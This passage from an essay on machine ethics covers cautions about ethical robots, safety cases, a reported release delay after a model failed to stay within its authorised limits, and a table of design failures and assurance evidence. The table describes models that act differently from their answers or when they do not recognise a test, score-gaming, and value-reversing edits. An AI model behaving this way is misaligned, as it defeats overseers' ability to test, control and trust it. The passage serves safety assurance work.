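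Some of the people closest to this research are cautious about using it. Winfield doubts that it would be wise to use explicitly ethical robots in the real world, and thinks they would need stricter regulation than other robots. Amanda Sharkey would keep robots out of roles that require moral understanding, which for her include looking after children and deciding whom to kill. She would call Winfield's robot, which keeps others from falling into a hole, a safety device. In her view, the home-care robot could call an ambulance, but it shouldn't decide alone whether to tell the patient's daughter about the first fall.

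### Good words and bad conduct

AI companies face the same question with much more capable systems. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long required such arguments for nuclear plants and railways. This method fits the definition of "safe enough" because the developer must state the use, the setting and the harms before claiming that the risk is low.

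In the same month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Such a model can presumably explain very well why an assistant should respect those limits. OpenAI found the problem by watching what the model did, and a written test of its moral views would not have been a substitute. The decision concerned only the model's public release. If a laboratory really is closed, a model too unreliable for the public could still be safe enough to use there.

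### Evidence for each design

The designs fail in different ways, so evidence that one is safe may be nearly useless for another. For example, a proof that a machine obeys its rules is of little use for a language model that has no fixed rules.

| Design | Typical failure | Evidence that would count as assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | No rule fits the case, or the machine follows a rule to a useless or cruel result | Proof that the machine obeys its rules, trials on cases its designers did not foresee, and a reliable handover to a person when the rules run out |
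| Utility-based | The machine raises its score in a way that nobody wanted | Trials in which cheating would pay, a separate check on how the people affected are doing, and firm limits on the actions open to it |
| Combined, with a modelled emotion | The parts conflict, or the emotion restrains the machine only after somebody is hurt | Records of which part decided each case, trials of the conflicts between parts, and staged accidents to check that the restraint works without stopping essential care |
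| Language model | The model gives good answers but acts differently, or changes its answer with the wording | Long trials of its actions, including some that it cannot recognise as tests, repeated requests in different words, and limits that hold even if the model ignores them |
| Any design that displays emotion | People trust the machine or depend on it more than its conduct justifies | Studies that follow users for months and check whether they understand what the machine cannot do |
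| Any design that someone can alter | A small change reverses the machine's values after it has passed its tests | Strict control over who can change it, and new tests after every change |
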